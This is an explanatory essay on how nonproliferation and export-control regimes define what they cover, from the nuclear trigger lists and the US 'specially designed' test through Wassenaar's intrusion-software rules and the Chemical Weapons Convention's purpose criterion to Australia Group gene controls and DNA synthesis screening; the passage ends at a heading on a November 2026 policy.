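Nuclear lists use a similar phrase, "especially designed or prepared", which comes from Article III.2 of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Parties may supply such equipment and material for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium, to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. The treaty does not define the phrase. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what it meant, according to the Zangger Committee (2026), which grew out of those meetings.

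The committee responded with a list of equipment and notes on how to recognise each kind. The current version is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). Its entry on pumps covers those especially designed or prepared to circulate a reactor's primary coolant, the fluid that carries heat out of the core. Paper mills also use pumps to move water, so the note describes what distinguishes a reactor pump, which may have elaborate seals against leaks, a motor enclosed with the pump, or a heavy rotating mass. The entry also includes pumps certified to the strictest class of an American engineering code for nuclear components. An official can check all this on the pump or in its papers without knowing what its designers intended.

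Equipment does not qualify simply because a nuclear plant uses it. In November 2025 the committee's 39 governments, which include China and Russia, deleted infrared analysers from the list. Plants that make heavy water, a material for some reactors, use these instruments, but nobody designs them especially for that work. The governments also clarified that the list covers heavy water only if it is for use in a reactor, so coverage depends on the buyer's purpose. Each government reserves the right to interpret the list as it sees fit.

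### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Physical clues can mislead, as they did in Iraq's case. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of tubes, 81 mm across, made of a very strong aluminium alloy. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a tube, the rotor, at very high speed, and some early designs used aluminium rotors. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought they were bodies for artillery rockets, because Iraq already made rockets of that diameter and the tubes' walls were too thick for a good rotor.

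Supporters of the centrifuge theory pointed to the tight manufacturing tolerances, which seemed excessive for a cheap rocket. The Zangger Committee's notes rely on features of this sort, but here the tolerances suggested the wrong use. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of any intended use other than rockets. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion reached the same conclusion.

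The dispute over the intended use of Iraq's aluminium tubes did not affect whether they were on a control list. The NSG's Dual-Use List covers aluminium tubes by strength and by diameter, above 75 mm, and both sides could agree that Iraq's tubes met both criteria. The trigger lists cover rotor tubes especially designed or prepared for centrifuges. Under that wording, the CIA and the Energy Department would have classified the same tube differently, and the design files that could have settled the question were in Baghdad.

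Measuring the items was enough to justify stopping the shipment, but it could not show whether Iraq had a nuclear programme. The American government mistakenly treated the items' presence on a control list as proof that Iraq had one.

### The American test: catch and release

In 2013 the United States replaced its officials' competing interpretations of "specially designed" with one written test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the test while taking over thousands of less sensitive military parts from the State Department's munitions list, and the State Department uses nearly the same wording for the items still on that list. BIS first "catches" items under two broad rules and then "releases" some of them.

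The first rule covers an item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions in a list entry. BIS illustrates the rule with a garage door opener and an entry for devices specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, and somebody could wire it to a detonator. But its range is short and its coding simple, so it lacks the properties that make a firing device work well. The rule would cover a transmitter with a long range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps.

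The second rule is much wider and applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. It catches any of these "for use in or with" an item that the control lists describe. That would include every screw in a fighter aircraft, so a part or program escapes if any one of the following is true:

- The government has already ruled that it belongs outside the "specially designed" entries.
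- It is a fastener, washer, spring, wire or another of the minor parts that the definition names.
- The same part, or one altered only to make it fit, serves in a product that has gone into production and is either unlisted or under the lightest controls.
- Its developers knew that it would serve both controlled products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones.
- Its developers had no particular product, or type of product, in mind.
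- Its developers meant it for unlisted products, alone or together with lightly controlled ones.

Suppose a company developed a bracket twenty years ago to hold a radio in a military aircraft. The second rule catches it. The bracket is not a fastener, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that other small parts do not qualify for the fastener release, however trivial they are. The screws that hold the bracket are released, but the bracket needs a licence wherever the military aircraft entry requires one. If a manufacturer of civil aircraft, which are under the lightest controls, then starts fitting the same bracket to a model in production, the bracket is released despite its military origin. The bracket has not changed, but refusing to export it would now achieve little, because foreign buyers could get it as a spare part for a civil aircraft.

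BIS gives the example of an engineer who takes a fuel pump from a civil aircraft in production and reshapes it to fit a military one. If nothing else changes, the pump counts as equivalent to the civil version and is released. If the engineer also uses stronger materials so that it pumps at a higher pressure, that release no longer applies. The pump then remains controlled unless another release applies, and none will if the engineer made the changes solely for the military aircraft.

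The three releases based on the developers' knowledge or intentions require documents from the time of development, such as contracts, marketing plans or patent applications. Without them, the part usually remains controlled. Companies therefore have a reason to record possible civil uses early, even if they expect no civil sales. Under today's test, the company that made the panel for India would have needed papers from the 1980s to prove its claim that it had built it only for the 4.9-inch press.

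BIS also uses the phrase in some exemptions, such as those for parts "specially designed" for an uncontrolled product. The releases do not apply to these exemptions, because releasing a part from one would bring it back under control.

While BIS was drafting the test, one commenter asked it to rely even less on design intent and more on the characteristics that give an item its military function. The final text kept both design intent and characteristics.

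The American definition also differs from the MTCR's, and BIS applies it to every dual-use entry that uses the term to control an item, including entries that come from the MTCR. The higher-pressure pump could be "specially designed" in the United States even if it worked equally well in a chemical plant, but that second use would take it outside the MTCR's definition.

### What happens when a regime leaves the term undefined

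Wassenaar members have no agreed definition of "specially designed". COCOM, from which Wassenaar inherited the phrase and much of its list, never settled on one either. A Dutch negotiator testified that COCOM members had generally understood the term to mean exclusive use, while American officials remembered it differently. Each Wassenaar member has to define the term itself, so identical lists can cover different parts. The vagueness may have made agreement easier, since members could accept an entry without settling exactly what it covered.

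The problems with "specially designed" became obvious when Wassenaar's members applied it to software. After the Arab Spring, reporters and activists found that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments such as those of Libya and Bahrain. Britain and France, which had come under particular criticism, each proposed new controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). In December 2013 the members, then 41, agreed to control products related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to either extract data or make the device carry out outside instructions.

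As Access Now explains, the entries control products that help people use intrusion software, such as the program a police force uses to run spyware on a suspect's phone, but not the intrusion software itself. If they did control the software itself, a traveller carrying an infected phone abroad might have been exporting it without a licence. But the members also controlled the technology needed to develop intrusion software, which caused problems for security researchers.

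A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program that exploits it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is real. The program meets the definition because it defeats the phone's protections and runs outside instructions. It was designed to break in, just as spyware is. The researcher differs from the spy in whose phone they attack, with whose permission, and what they do afterwards, but "specially designed" does not cover any of these. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the controls implicitly involve software flaws and the code that exploits them, which had not been regulated before.

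The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) published its proposal to adopt the entries in May and took comments until 20 July. The Government Contractor reported that BIS said the entries would include network penetration-testing products, which companies buy to attack their own systems and find the weak points. Even supporters of controls on spyware had doubts. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) described the draft as lacking strong and clear protections for security research. By late July officials were saying they would issue a second proposal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015).

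Wassenaar's members narrowed the entries in December 2017. They substituted "command and control" for broader wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software. They also exempted technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to cyber attacks. The United States did not adopt the revised entries until 2021. Its regulations now define "vulnerability disclosure" as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. The revised entries still define items by their design, but the exemption depends on purpose, because only what people were doing with the code distinguished researchers from spies.

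### Software for reading satellite images

In January 2020 BIS imposed a temporary control on software "specially designed" to train neural networks (programs that learn from examples) to analyse satellite and aerial images automatically. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

Besides using the phrase "specially designed", BIS required the software to do four things. It had to let users mark objects in an image as examples through a graphical interface, adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation, train a network on them, and use the trained network to find the same kind of object in other images.

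The four conditions made the entry clearer than the one on intrusion software, but much easier to avoid. The entry did not cover a program that skipped the colour adjustment. It also did not cover a general toolkit for training networks on any images, because nobody had designed it specifically for satellite pictures, although a competent programmer could have used one to build the same system. The conditions did not separate military from civil work either. Marking tanks and marking houses requires the same software, and the regulation gave vehicles and houses as examples of what a user might look for.

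## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention cover chemicals it does not name?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines a chemical weapon by what its holder intends to do with it. This rule, the general purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody had made when governments signed the treaty. The drafters chose it because harmless and harmful users may hold the same chemical, a problem that later affected Wassenaar's controls on intrusion software. For example, waterworks disinfect water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. No property of the gas distinguishes the two uses, and nobody designed it for either.

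### The definition in Article II

Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently "through its chemical action on life processes". This excludes a bomb that kills by blast. Caffeine qualifies because a large enough dose is fatal and the article sets no minimum toxicity. The definition covers chemicals of any origin, including ricin, which castor beans contain, and poisons that form only when two ingredients mix inside a shell. It does not cover chemicals that harm only plants, as India's National Authority's *Fundamental Provisions* points out. But a herbicide could count as a chemical weapon if somebody deliberately used it to poison people, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*.

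A definition this broad takes in much of ordinary industry, so the article then has to let industry out. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon, and so is every precursor (a chemical that reacts at any stage in making one), unless its holder intends it for one of four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks;
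- military uses that do not rely on poisoning, such as fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The treaty lists the permitted purposes and forbids all others, so its drafters did not have to anticipate every way of using a poison.

The exception for permitted purposes holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". India's National Authority, the office that applies the treaty in India, describes this condition as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent test. Suppose a government claims that it makes sarin to test gas masks. A few hundred grams would be consistent with that purpose, but if the government had made 20 tonnes, an inspector could reject the claim without knowing what the officials intended. The condition on types works similarly. The American government's commentary, the US Chemical Weapons Convention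 Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, gives the example of using nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it.

For hardware, Article II again uses design as the test. Shells, spray tanks and other devices are chemical weapons, even when empty, if their makers "specifically designed" them to harm people by releasing toxic chemicals. Equipment specifically designed for use directly with them is also a chemical weapon. The American commentary interprets "directly" as "solely", so an ordinary howitzer that can also fire gas shells is not a chemical weapon. The drafters could rely on design here because a gas shell differs from other shells, whereas a drum of chlorine looks the same whoever owns it.

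### How the schedules choose and describe chemicals

The CWC's ban on chemical weapons is not limited to the chemicals in its three schedules. The schedules identify the chemicals whose makers have to report to the OPCW and admit its inspectors.

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists what governments should consider when placing a chemical on a schedule. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that have little or no permitted use and that states have made or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk, for instance because they closely resemble a listed chemical or turn into one in a single final step. Schedule 2 is for toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 is for dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in large quantities. The schedules therefore reflect commercial use as much as danger. Hydrogen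 cyanide has been used as a chemical weapon, but the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) places it in Schedule 3. Plastics makers use it in bulk, and the strictest rules would have shut them down.

Some entries in the Convention's schedules name a single chemical, such as ricin, and others describe a family of chemicals. The first entry in Schedule 1, as printed in OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, is a template with two blanks. One can be filled by any of four small groups of one to three carbon atoms, and the other by any group of up to ten carbon atoms in a chain or ring. The nerve agents sarin and soman are two ways of filling in the blanks.

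The entry covers 3,516 chemicals, even without counting rings and mirror-image forms. A carbon chain of up to ten atoms, straight or branched, can be arranged in 879 ways, and there are four choices for the other blank. Probably nobody has ever made most of these chemicals. By comparison, states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals, from all three schedules together, between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority. Like a performance threshold, the ten-carbon limit excludes whatever falls just past it. A relative of sarin with an eleven-carbon chain is outside the entry, though the ban still covers it.

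### Quantities that trigger declaration and inspection

Each schedule has its own quantities, most of them annual totals for one site.

| Chemicals | A site must declare above | The OPCW may inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g, for research and medical laboratories | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
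| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| One unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The convention also limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which it may hold only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A country must make most of what it needs at a single small facility, in vessels of at most 100 litres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

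The last two rows cover organic chemicals (carbon compounds) that are not on any schedule. Inspectors visit plants that make them because of what the equipment there could make. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have the lower declaration threshold, probably because nerve agents contain phosphorus and often fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulfur. A site that makes only explosives or hydrocarbons is exempt.

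Consider an imaginary chemical site and its activities over one year.

| Activity | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a Schedule 2 precursor | 12 tonnes | Declares it and is open to inspection |
| Makes triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 precursor | 120 tonnes | Declares it, but is below the inspection threshold |
| Makes an unscheduled flame retardant containing phosphorus | 90 tonnes | Declares the plant, but is below the inspection threshold |
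| Makes other unscheduled organic chemicals | 100 tonnes | Declares nothing more, since the site's unscheduled total is 190 tonnes |
| Makes HN2, a Schedule 1 blister agent that is also a cancer drug, for medical research | 60 g | Declares nothing |
| Buys chlorine | 5,000 tonnes | Declares nothing |

The site is open to inspection because of its 12 tonnes of precursor, the smallest entry in the table apart from the cancer drug. Using a Schedule 2 chemical counts as well as making it, but only production counts for Schedule 3, so the site could buy its triethanolamine from another company and not have to declare it. The inspection threshold applies to each of the previous three years, so if the site used 12 tonnes of the precursor in 2025 and 9 tonnes a year afterwards, it would stay open to inspection until the end of 2028.

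Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 visit and may stay for 96 hours. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, they check for Schedule 1 chemicals, compare the site's records with its declaration and look for signs that the owner has diverted chemicals to weapons. Visits to makers of unscheduled chemicals are shorter, at 24 hours, and much rarer. A country can receive at most 20 visits a year to its Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants combined, and fewer if it has declared fewer than 340 of them. India's National Authority has counted more than 500 unscheduled sites in most years, so visits to an Indian site would be at least 25 years apart on average.

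### Chlorine

The 5,000 tonnes of chlorine in the example go unreported because chlorine is not on any schedule and is not an organic chemical. But anyone who fills a cylinder with chlorine to drop on a town has a chemical weapon, because the Convention forbids that purpose.

Syria's civil war tested the Convention's coverage of unlisted chemicals. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, OPCW inspectors concluded that somebody had probably used chlorine, which is unlisted, as a weapon. An OPCW staff member objected that the evidence did not support an earlier version of the finding, and Fernando Arias, the organisation's director-general, publicly stood by the conclusion in November 2019. The dispute was about what had happened in Douma, and listing chlorine would not have settled it.

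The criterion worked for chlorine once there was an attack to investigate. It helps much less before an attack, because the "types and quantities" test cannot detect a small diversion from a large legitimate trade. Ordinary leaks and measurement errors could account for a missing tonne of chlorine at the imaginary site, which is 0.02% of what it buys in a year.

### The Novichok agents before and after listing

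Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, and none of the agents was on a schedule when the CWC took effect. Pearson (2002), in *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, a report on a NATO workshop, rejected some people's view that this was a hole in the treaty, because the schedules were never meant to be comprehensive and never could be. The Novichok agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was not on any schedule, but it was still a chemical weapon under the treaty.

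Being unlisted did affect inspections. When inspectors take samples at an industrial plant, they are looking for undeclared scheduled chemicals, which did not include Novichok agents before the listing. Because Novichok agents contain phosphorus and fluorine, a plant making them would have fallen into the unscheduled category, but only if it made more than 30 tonnes a year, which is far more than an assassination requires.

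The parties added the agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first such change since the treaty took effect, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The new entries include broad families of chemicals as well as a single chemical. In 2020, the OPCW analysed samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny and reported a poison that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list, though the purpose test still covered it. At the OPCW's conference in 2021, Britain rejected Russia's claim that Russia could not investigate the case, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, a report on the meeting.

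### Drugs that act on the brain

The weakest part of the criterion is the last of the four permitted purposes, law enforcement, because the treaty does not define the term. *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), an editorial in a bulletin edited by Matthew Meselson and Julian Perry Robinson, predicted trouble three years before the treaty took effect, asking, "Whose law? What law? Enforcement where? By whom?"

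The editorial traces the gap to the negotiations. A minority of states wanted the treaty to allow disabling chemicals beyond those police already used. Others wanted to allow only domestic law enforcement and riot control, and one state needed to protect its use of poison for executions. Facing an August 1992 deadline, the negotiators settled for ambiguous wording. Parties have to name the tear gases and similar agents they hold for riot control, but not the other chemicals they hold for law enforcement. The only express limit on those other chemicals is that they may not come from Schedule 1.

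In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by filling the building with an aerosol that acted on the central nervous system. The siege left 129 hostages dead, according to a US State Department statement in ANI's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Drugs of this kind, such as the opioid fentanyl, are medicines when a doctor controls the dose. The OPCW's scientific advisers found that an aerosol leaves very little margin for safety, because the drug spreads unevenly, people react differently to it, and police have to use a lot for it to work quickly. The advisers also concluded that such drugs are not riot control agents, which usually cause only temporary irritation of the senses.

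In December 2021 the parties voted 85 to 10 to treat the aerosolised use of drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, as "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) settles only how the treaty's law enforcement exception applies to this use, without amending the treaty or adding to its schedules. Hospitals can still use fentanyl, and the decision does not mention injections. It does note that a device specifically designed to harm people by releasing such an aerosol is itself a chemical weapon.

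Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it would ban and that about 10,000 such substances were used in farming, medicine and other fields, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The number is a weak objection because the decision does not restrict those uses. The lack of names is a fairer complaint, because a police force has to work out for itself whether a product acts mainly on the central nervous system. But a list of names would have left out drugs developed later. The State of Palestine (2021) abstained and explained that it did so on principle, not because it opposed the aim.

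Police may still use tear gas, and the states that lost the vote have not accepted the majority's reading, so the State Department went too far when it said the vote had effectively ended the exemption. In 2018, Russia had argued that the treaty did not regulate police use of these aerosols at all. It took the parties 19 years after the Moscow siege to agree even this much. A definition based on purpose doesn't become outdated the way a numerical threshold does, but governments still have to agree on what the purposes mean.

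### Objections and replies

Intent is hard to prove, but the condition on types and quantities largely avoids the need to prove it for chemicals with few legitimate uses. The treaty applies the same reasoning to factories. If a plant makes an unlisted chemical that could be used as a weapon, and nobody in the country has a permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year, the treaty treats the plant as a chemical weapons factory, with few exceptions, without requiring evidence of its managers' intent. This approach fails for chlorine, which has many legitimate uses, so investigators need documents, witnesses or an actual attack to establish intent.

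For hard cases, the CWC lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not, with only 12 hours' notice. No party had requested one as of 2016, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Governments avoid such requests, perhaps because making one amounts to a public accusation.

A second objection is that inspectors and customs officers work from lists, however the treaty defines a chemical weapon. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the treaty's controls on transfers concern only scheduled chemicals. Since 2000, parties have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with one another. A customs officer can compare a code on a form with a code in a handbook, but has no similar way to check a buyer's purpose. The American commentary expected most governments to look to the schedules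 to decide what counts as a chemical weapon. Pearson reported in 2002 that the treaty's scope had been narrowing in practice.

Defenders of the criterion can accept all this and still want both the criterion and the lists. Lists give officials routine work, and the broader ban lets a government act when it learns of a plot involving an unlisted chemical. The informal regimes' catch-all controls similarly let governments act on exports of unlisted items. The arrangement depends on officials remembering that a chemical can be banned even if it is not listed, and Pearson's report suggests that some had forgotten this within five years.

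The most practical worry is that national laws may leave out the general purpose criterion. The CWC binds governments, and a person or company breaks the law only if a national statute includes the ban. If a parliament copies the schedules but leaves out Article II, someone in that country can make an unlisted poison for a terrorist group without committing a chemical weapons offence. Pearson therefore wanted every party to write the criterion into its own legislation, so that no country became a safe haven for suppliers. This takes little drafting. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (2018) copies the purpose test and the condition on types and quantities into its definition of a chemical weapon. The Act also permits law enforcement purposes only "within the State", which settles where enforcement may take place under Botswana's law.

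## How does the Australia Group define a gene by what it does?

The CWC can define chemical weapons by toxicity first and then by purpose because a chemical acts on the body as it is, whereas a gene has no effect until a living cell reads it. Genes are stretches of DNA (or, in some viruses, RNA) that carry instructions, mostly for making proteins, and a gene that is important in one organism may do nothing in another. The Australia Group's members, who license exports that could help make chemical or biological weapons, therefore define the genes they cover partly by their source and partly by what they do.

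Australia Group members first controlled biological agents in the early 1990s, after evidence that weapons programmes had obtained dual-use materials. Their current *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) includes 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, two fungi and 22 toxins. It covers a pathogen as an isolated live culture or as living material deliberately contaminated with it. The list has a separate entry for genes because a gene on its own is neither of these, and companies now make genes to order.

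### Three clauses, one of them about function

The entry applies to genetically modified organisms and to "genetic elements", such as chromosomes, genomes and smaller pieces of DNA. It covers them if they contain or code for any of the following:

- (a) a gene specific to a listed virus, or a protein made from such a gene;
- (b) a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus, if the gene or its products are a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health, or if it "could endow or enhance pathogenicity";
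- (c) a listed toxin or one of its subunits, the parts that make it up.

Under a technical note, a gene endows or enhances pathogenicity (the ability to cause disease) if adding it to another organism is likely to enable or increase that organism's "ability to be used to deliberately cause disease or death". The note's examples include changes that help an organism spread or resist medical treatment.

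Only clause (b) requires officials to judge function. Under the other two clauses, they only need to identify the virus or toxin. Viruses and bacteria are probably treated differently because most viruses have few genes and need nearly all of them to infect a cell, while a bacterium has thousands, most of which simply keep it alive. Controlling every gene of every listed bacterium would cover many genes with ordinary functions.

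Even under clause (b), a gene's function matters only if the gene is specific to a listed organism. The list doesn't define "specific to", and a gene can stop qualifying when biologists find it in a harmless relative. A dangerous gene from an unlisted bacterium is outside the entry unless it codes for a listed toxin, though a government might still stop the sale under its catch-all controls.

Changes to the list of organisms therefore change which genes need a licence. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2023) included lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus. The members removed the virus in March 2026, so clause (a) no longer covers its genes.

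Clause (a) also covers useful products. One approved Ebola vaccine is a different virus that carries an Ebola gene, and both viruses are on the list. The members exempt vaccines that have marketing approval or authorisation for a clinical trial, so a company can ship this one without an export licence. The exemption does not cover a laboratory that sends out the same gene for basic research.

The EU, the UK and the United States all number their entry for genes 1C353. Florida International University's *ECCN 1C353*, which reproduces the American text as of 2020, has the three clauses in the same order. It also refers to the viruses, bacteria and fungi on the separate list of plant pathogens.

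### Two genes from one bacterium

Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make Shiga toxin, which causes severe food poisoning. The Australia Group's control list includes both the toxin and the strains that make it.

The first gene helps the bacterium digest milk sugar. It doesn't come from a virus, so clause (a) doesn't apply. It fails both conditions in clause (b), because harmless strains of *E. coli* also have it and it doesn't make anyone ill. It doesn't code for a toxin, which rules out clause (c). This entry therefore doesn't require a licence to export it.

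The second gene codes for Shiga toxin. Clause (c) covers it by name, so nobody needs to assess what it would do in a new host. The clause also covers an otherwise harmless bacterium engineered to carry this gene.

A technical note exempts all genetic sequences from these strains except those that code for Shiga toxin or its subunits, probably because *E. coli* is a standard laboratory organism. No other listed bacterium has such an exemption, so officials have to apply clause (b) to the other bacteria gene by gene.

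| Gene | Clause that decides | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Milk-sugar gene from a listed *E. coli* strain | None | No |
| Shiga toxin gene from the same strain | (c), by the toxin's name | Yes |
| Gene specific to a listed virus, with no known role in disease | (a), by the virus's name | Yes |
| Gene specific to another listed bacterium, which helps it cause disease | (b), by function | Yes |
| Gene specific to the same bacterium, which only helps it repair its cell wall | (b), by function | Probably not |

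The last row includes "probably" because a bacterium that can't repair its wall can't infect anybody, and in that sense almost any gene a pathogen needs to survive contributes to disease. Clause (b) excludes such genes only if officials interpret "enhance" as adding to what the recipient organism could already do, and most recipients can already repair their own walls.

### From "known to enhance" to "could endow or enhance"

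Before 2017, members controlled sequences "associated with the pathogenicity" of listed microorganisms. The American version, reproduced in University of Colorado Boulder's *Export Control Classification Number (ECCN): 1C353*, defined these as sequences specific to a listed microorganism that either were a significant hazard or were "known to enhance" an organism's ability to cause serious harm.

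The members replaced this wording at their June 2017 plenary. Officials no longer had to consider what a virus's genes do. For bacteria and fungi, "known to enhance" became "could endow or enhance". Under the old wording, an unstudied gene could escape the second test because its effects were unknown. The new wording can cover a gene on reasonable suspicion, although the technical note narrows this by requiring that the effect be "likely".

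The Australia Group (2017) gave no reason for the change in its statement after the plenary, and mentioned only continuing work to refine the lists. BIS adopted the new wording in April 2018 through the Federal Register's *Implementation of the February 2017 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions* (2018). It said that the wording clarified the controls without expanding them, and it expected no extra licence applications. That is hard to reconcile with the text, since the old definition required evidence of hazard for a virus's genes and the new one doesn't. BIS may already have been treating every gene of a listed virus as hazardous, in which case the new wording matched its existing practice.

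In a second revision in 2022, the members added the proteins made from viral genes to clause (a). The previous text on viruses had dealt only with the risk of the genetic sequence itself, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023). Proteins carry out most of the processes in a cell, so the addition brought the clause closer to defining a gene by what it does, without requiring a test of its function.

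The same rule shows how a definition by product can become unclear. In May 2022 BIS had proposed controls on four marine toxins, which the members added to their list that July. One commenter on the proposal asked whether it would control any genes. BIS replied that the entry covers any genetic element that codes for a listed toxin and that no clarification was needed. Genes code for proteins, so that answer is clear for a protein such as ricin. It is much less clear for the marine toxins, which are not proteins and which algae and microbes make through a series of chemical steps.

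Older wording can also remain in use outside the group. China is not a member, and China Daily's English text of the *Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Biological Agents* (2015) still used the phrase "associated with the pathogenicity".

### When nobody knows what a gene does

Biologists have studied the genes of a few pathogens closely and those of many others hardly at all. Their evidence also comes from particular hosts. A gene that helps bacteria collect the iron they need may determine whether they make an animal ill, yet harmless soil bacteria have genes that do the same thing. The technical note refers to "a recipient organism" without specifying which, so two experts with different recipients in mind can reach different conclusions about the same gene.

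Exporters still need an answer before they ship. In a September 2023 letter answering written questions about 1C353, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged that its regulations don't define "gene" and that it was considering whether to issue public guidance. It also declined to set a minimum length. Genes vary widely in size, and some still work after losing a large part of their sequence, while others stop working after a single nucleotide, one of the units that make up DNA, is changed.

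BIS instead presumes that a gene is functional, and therefore controlled, if the closest match to its sequence is a protein specific to a listed organism. The exporter can overturn this presumption only with conclusive evidence that the gene doesn't work. A gene known to have no biological function falls into EAR99, the residual class of goods that rarely need a licence. In practice, officials start with sequence similarity and consider function mainly when the exporter tries to prove that the gene has none. The developer of an aircraft part that might be "specially designed" also has to supply evidence to avoid control, but it can look in old contracts, while the exporter of a gene may need laboratory tests.

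BIS treated missing evidence the opposite way for bird flu. The Australia Group lists only avian influenza viruses of high pathogenicity, as defined by the World Organisation for Animal Health, the EU or national regulators. In the same letter, BIS agreed that many strains are not controlled unless data show that they are highly pathogenic, whereas a gene stays on the list when evidence is missing. There is a practical case for the difference, since most bird flu strains are mild and laboratories exchange them constantly to track outbreaks.

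The members controlled DNA synthesizers, the machines that make genes, by ordinary performance parameters rather than by function. Since 2018 the American list has covered automated machines designed to make continuous strands longer than 1,500 nucleotides with an error rate below 5% in a single run. A maker can check these parameters without knowing what a customer will build. For the software that runs such machines, the members returned to function. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* rule that followed their May 2021 decision covers programs capable of "designing and building functional genetic elements" from digital sequence data, a criterion similar to the capability tests that governments want for AI models.

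### "Sequences of concern"

Export rules don't apply when a laboratory buys DNA from a supplier in its own country. Some governments therefore ask suppliers to screen orders by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The sequences that suppliers should flag are called sequences of concern.

Domestic rules on genes can differ a good deal from export controls. Australia's scheme for laboratories that hold security-sensitive biological agents does not currently regulate genes and DNA, according to the Australian CDC's *SSBA fact sheet 5* (2026).

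Screening of synthetic DNA in the United States began as a voluntary practice. The US health department's 2010 *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* recommended looking for matches over 200 nucleotides. Industry developed its own standards from the practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The department's revised guidance, in the Federal Register (2023), broadened screening to sequences that may contribute to pathogenicity or harm in a new genetic setting. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

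The 2024 framework was meant to move from screening sequences by resemblance to screening them by function on 13 October 2026. An interagency group was to assess the science before that date. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*, the framework called for efforts to screen for sequences known to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity, even when they didn't come from a regulated organism. Clause (b) is narrower, since it applies only to genes specific to listed organisms.

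A gene's similarity to a known sequence is an imperfect proxy for its function, which is what matters. Harmless genes can resemble those of a dangerous organism, and genes with the same function can have different sequences. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that a study in *Science* in October 2025 found a gap of this kind in screening software, which screening companies fixed before the study was published.

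But suppliers could hardly apply a functional standard without guidance on which functions counted. In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026, eleven days before the change was due, that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

### The November 2026 policy

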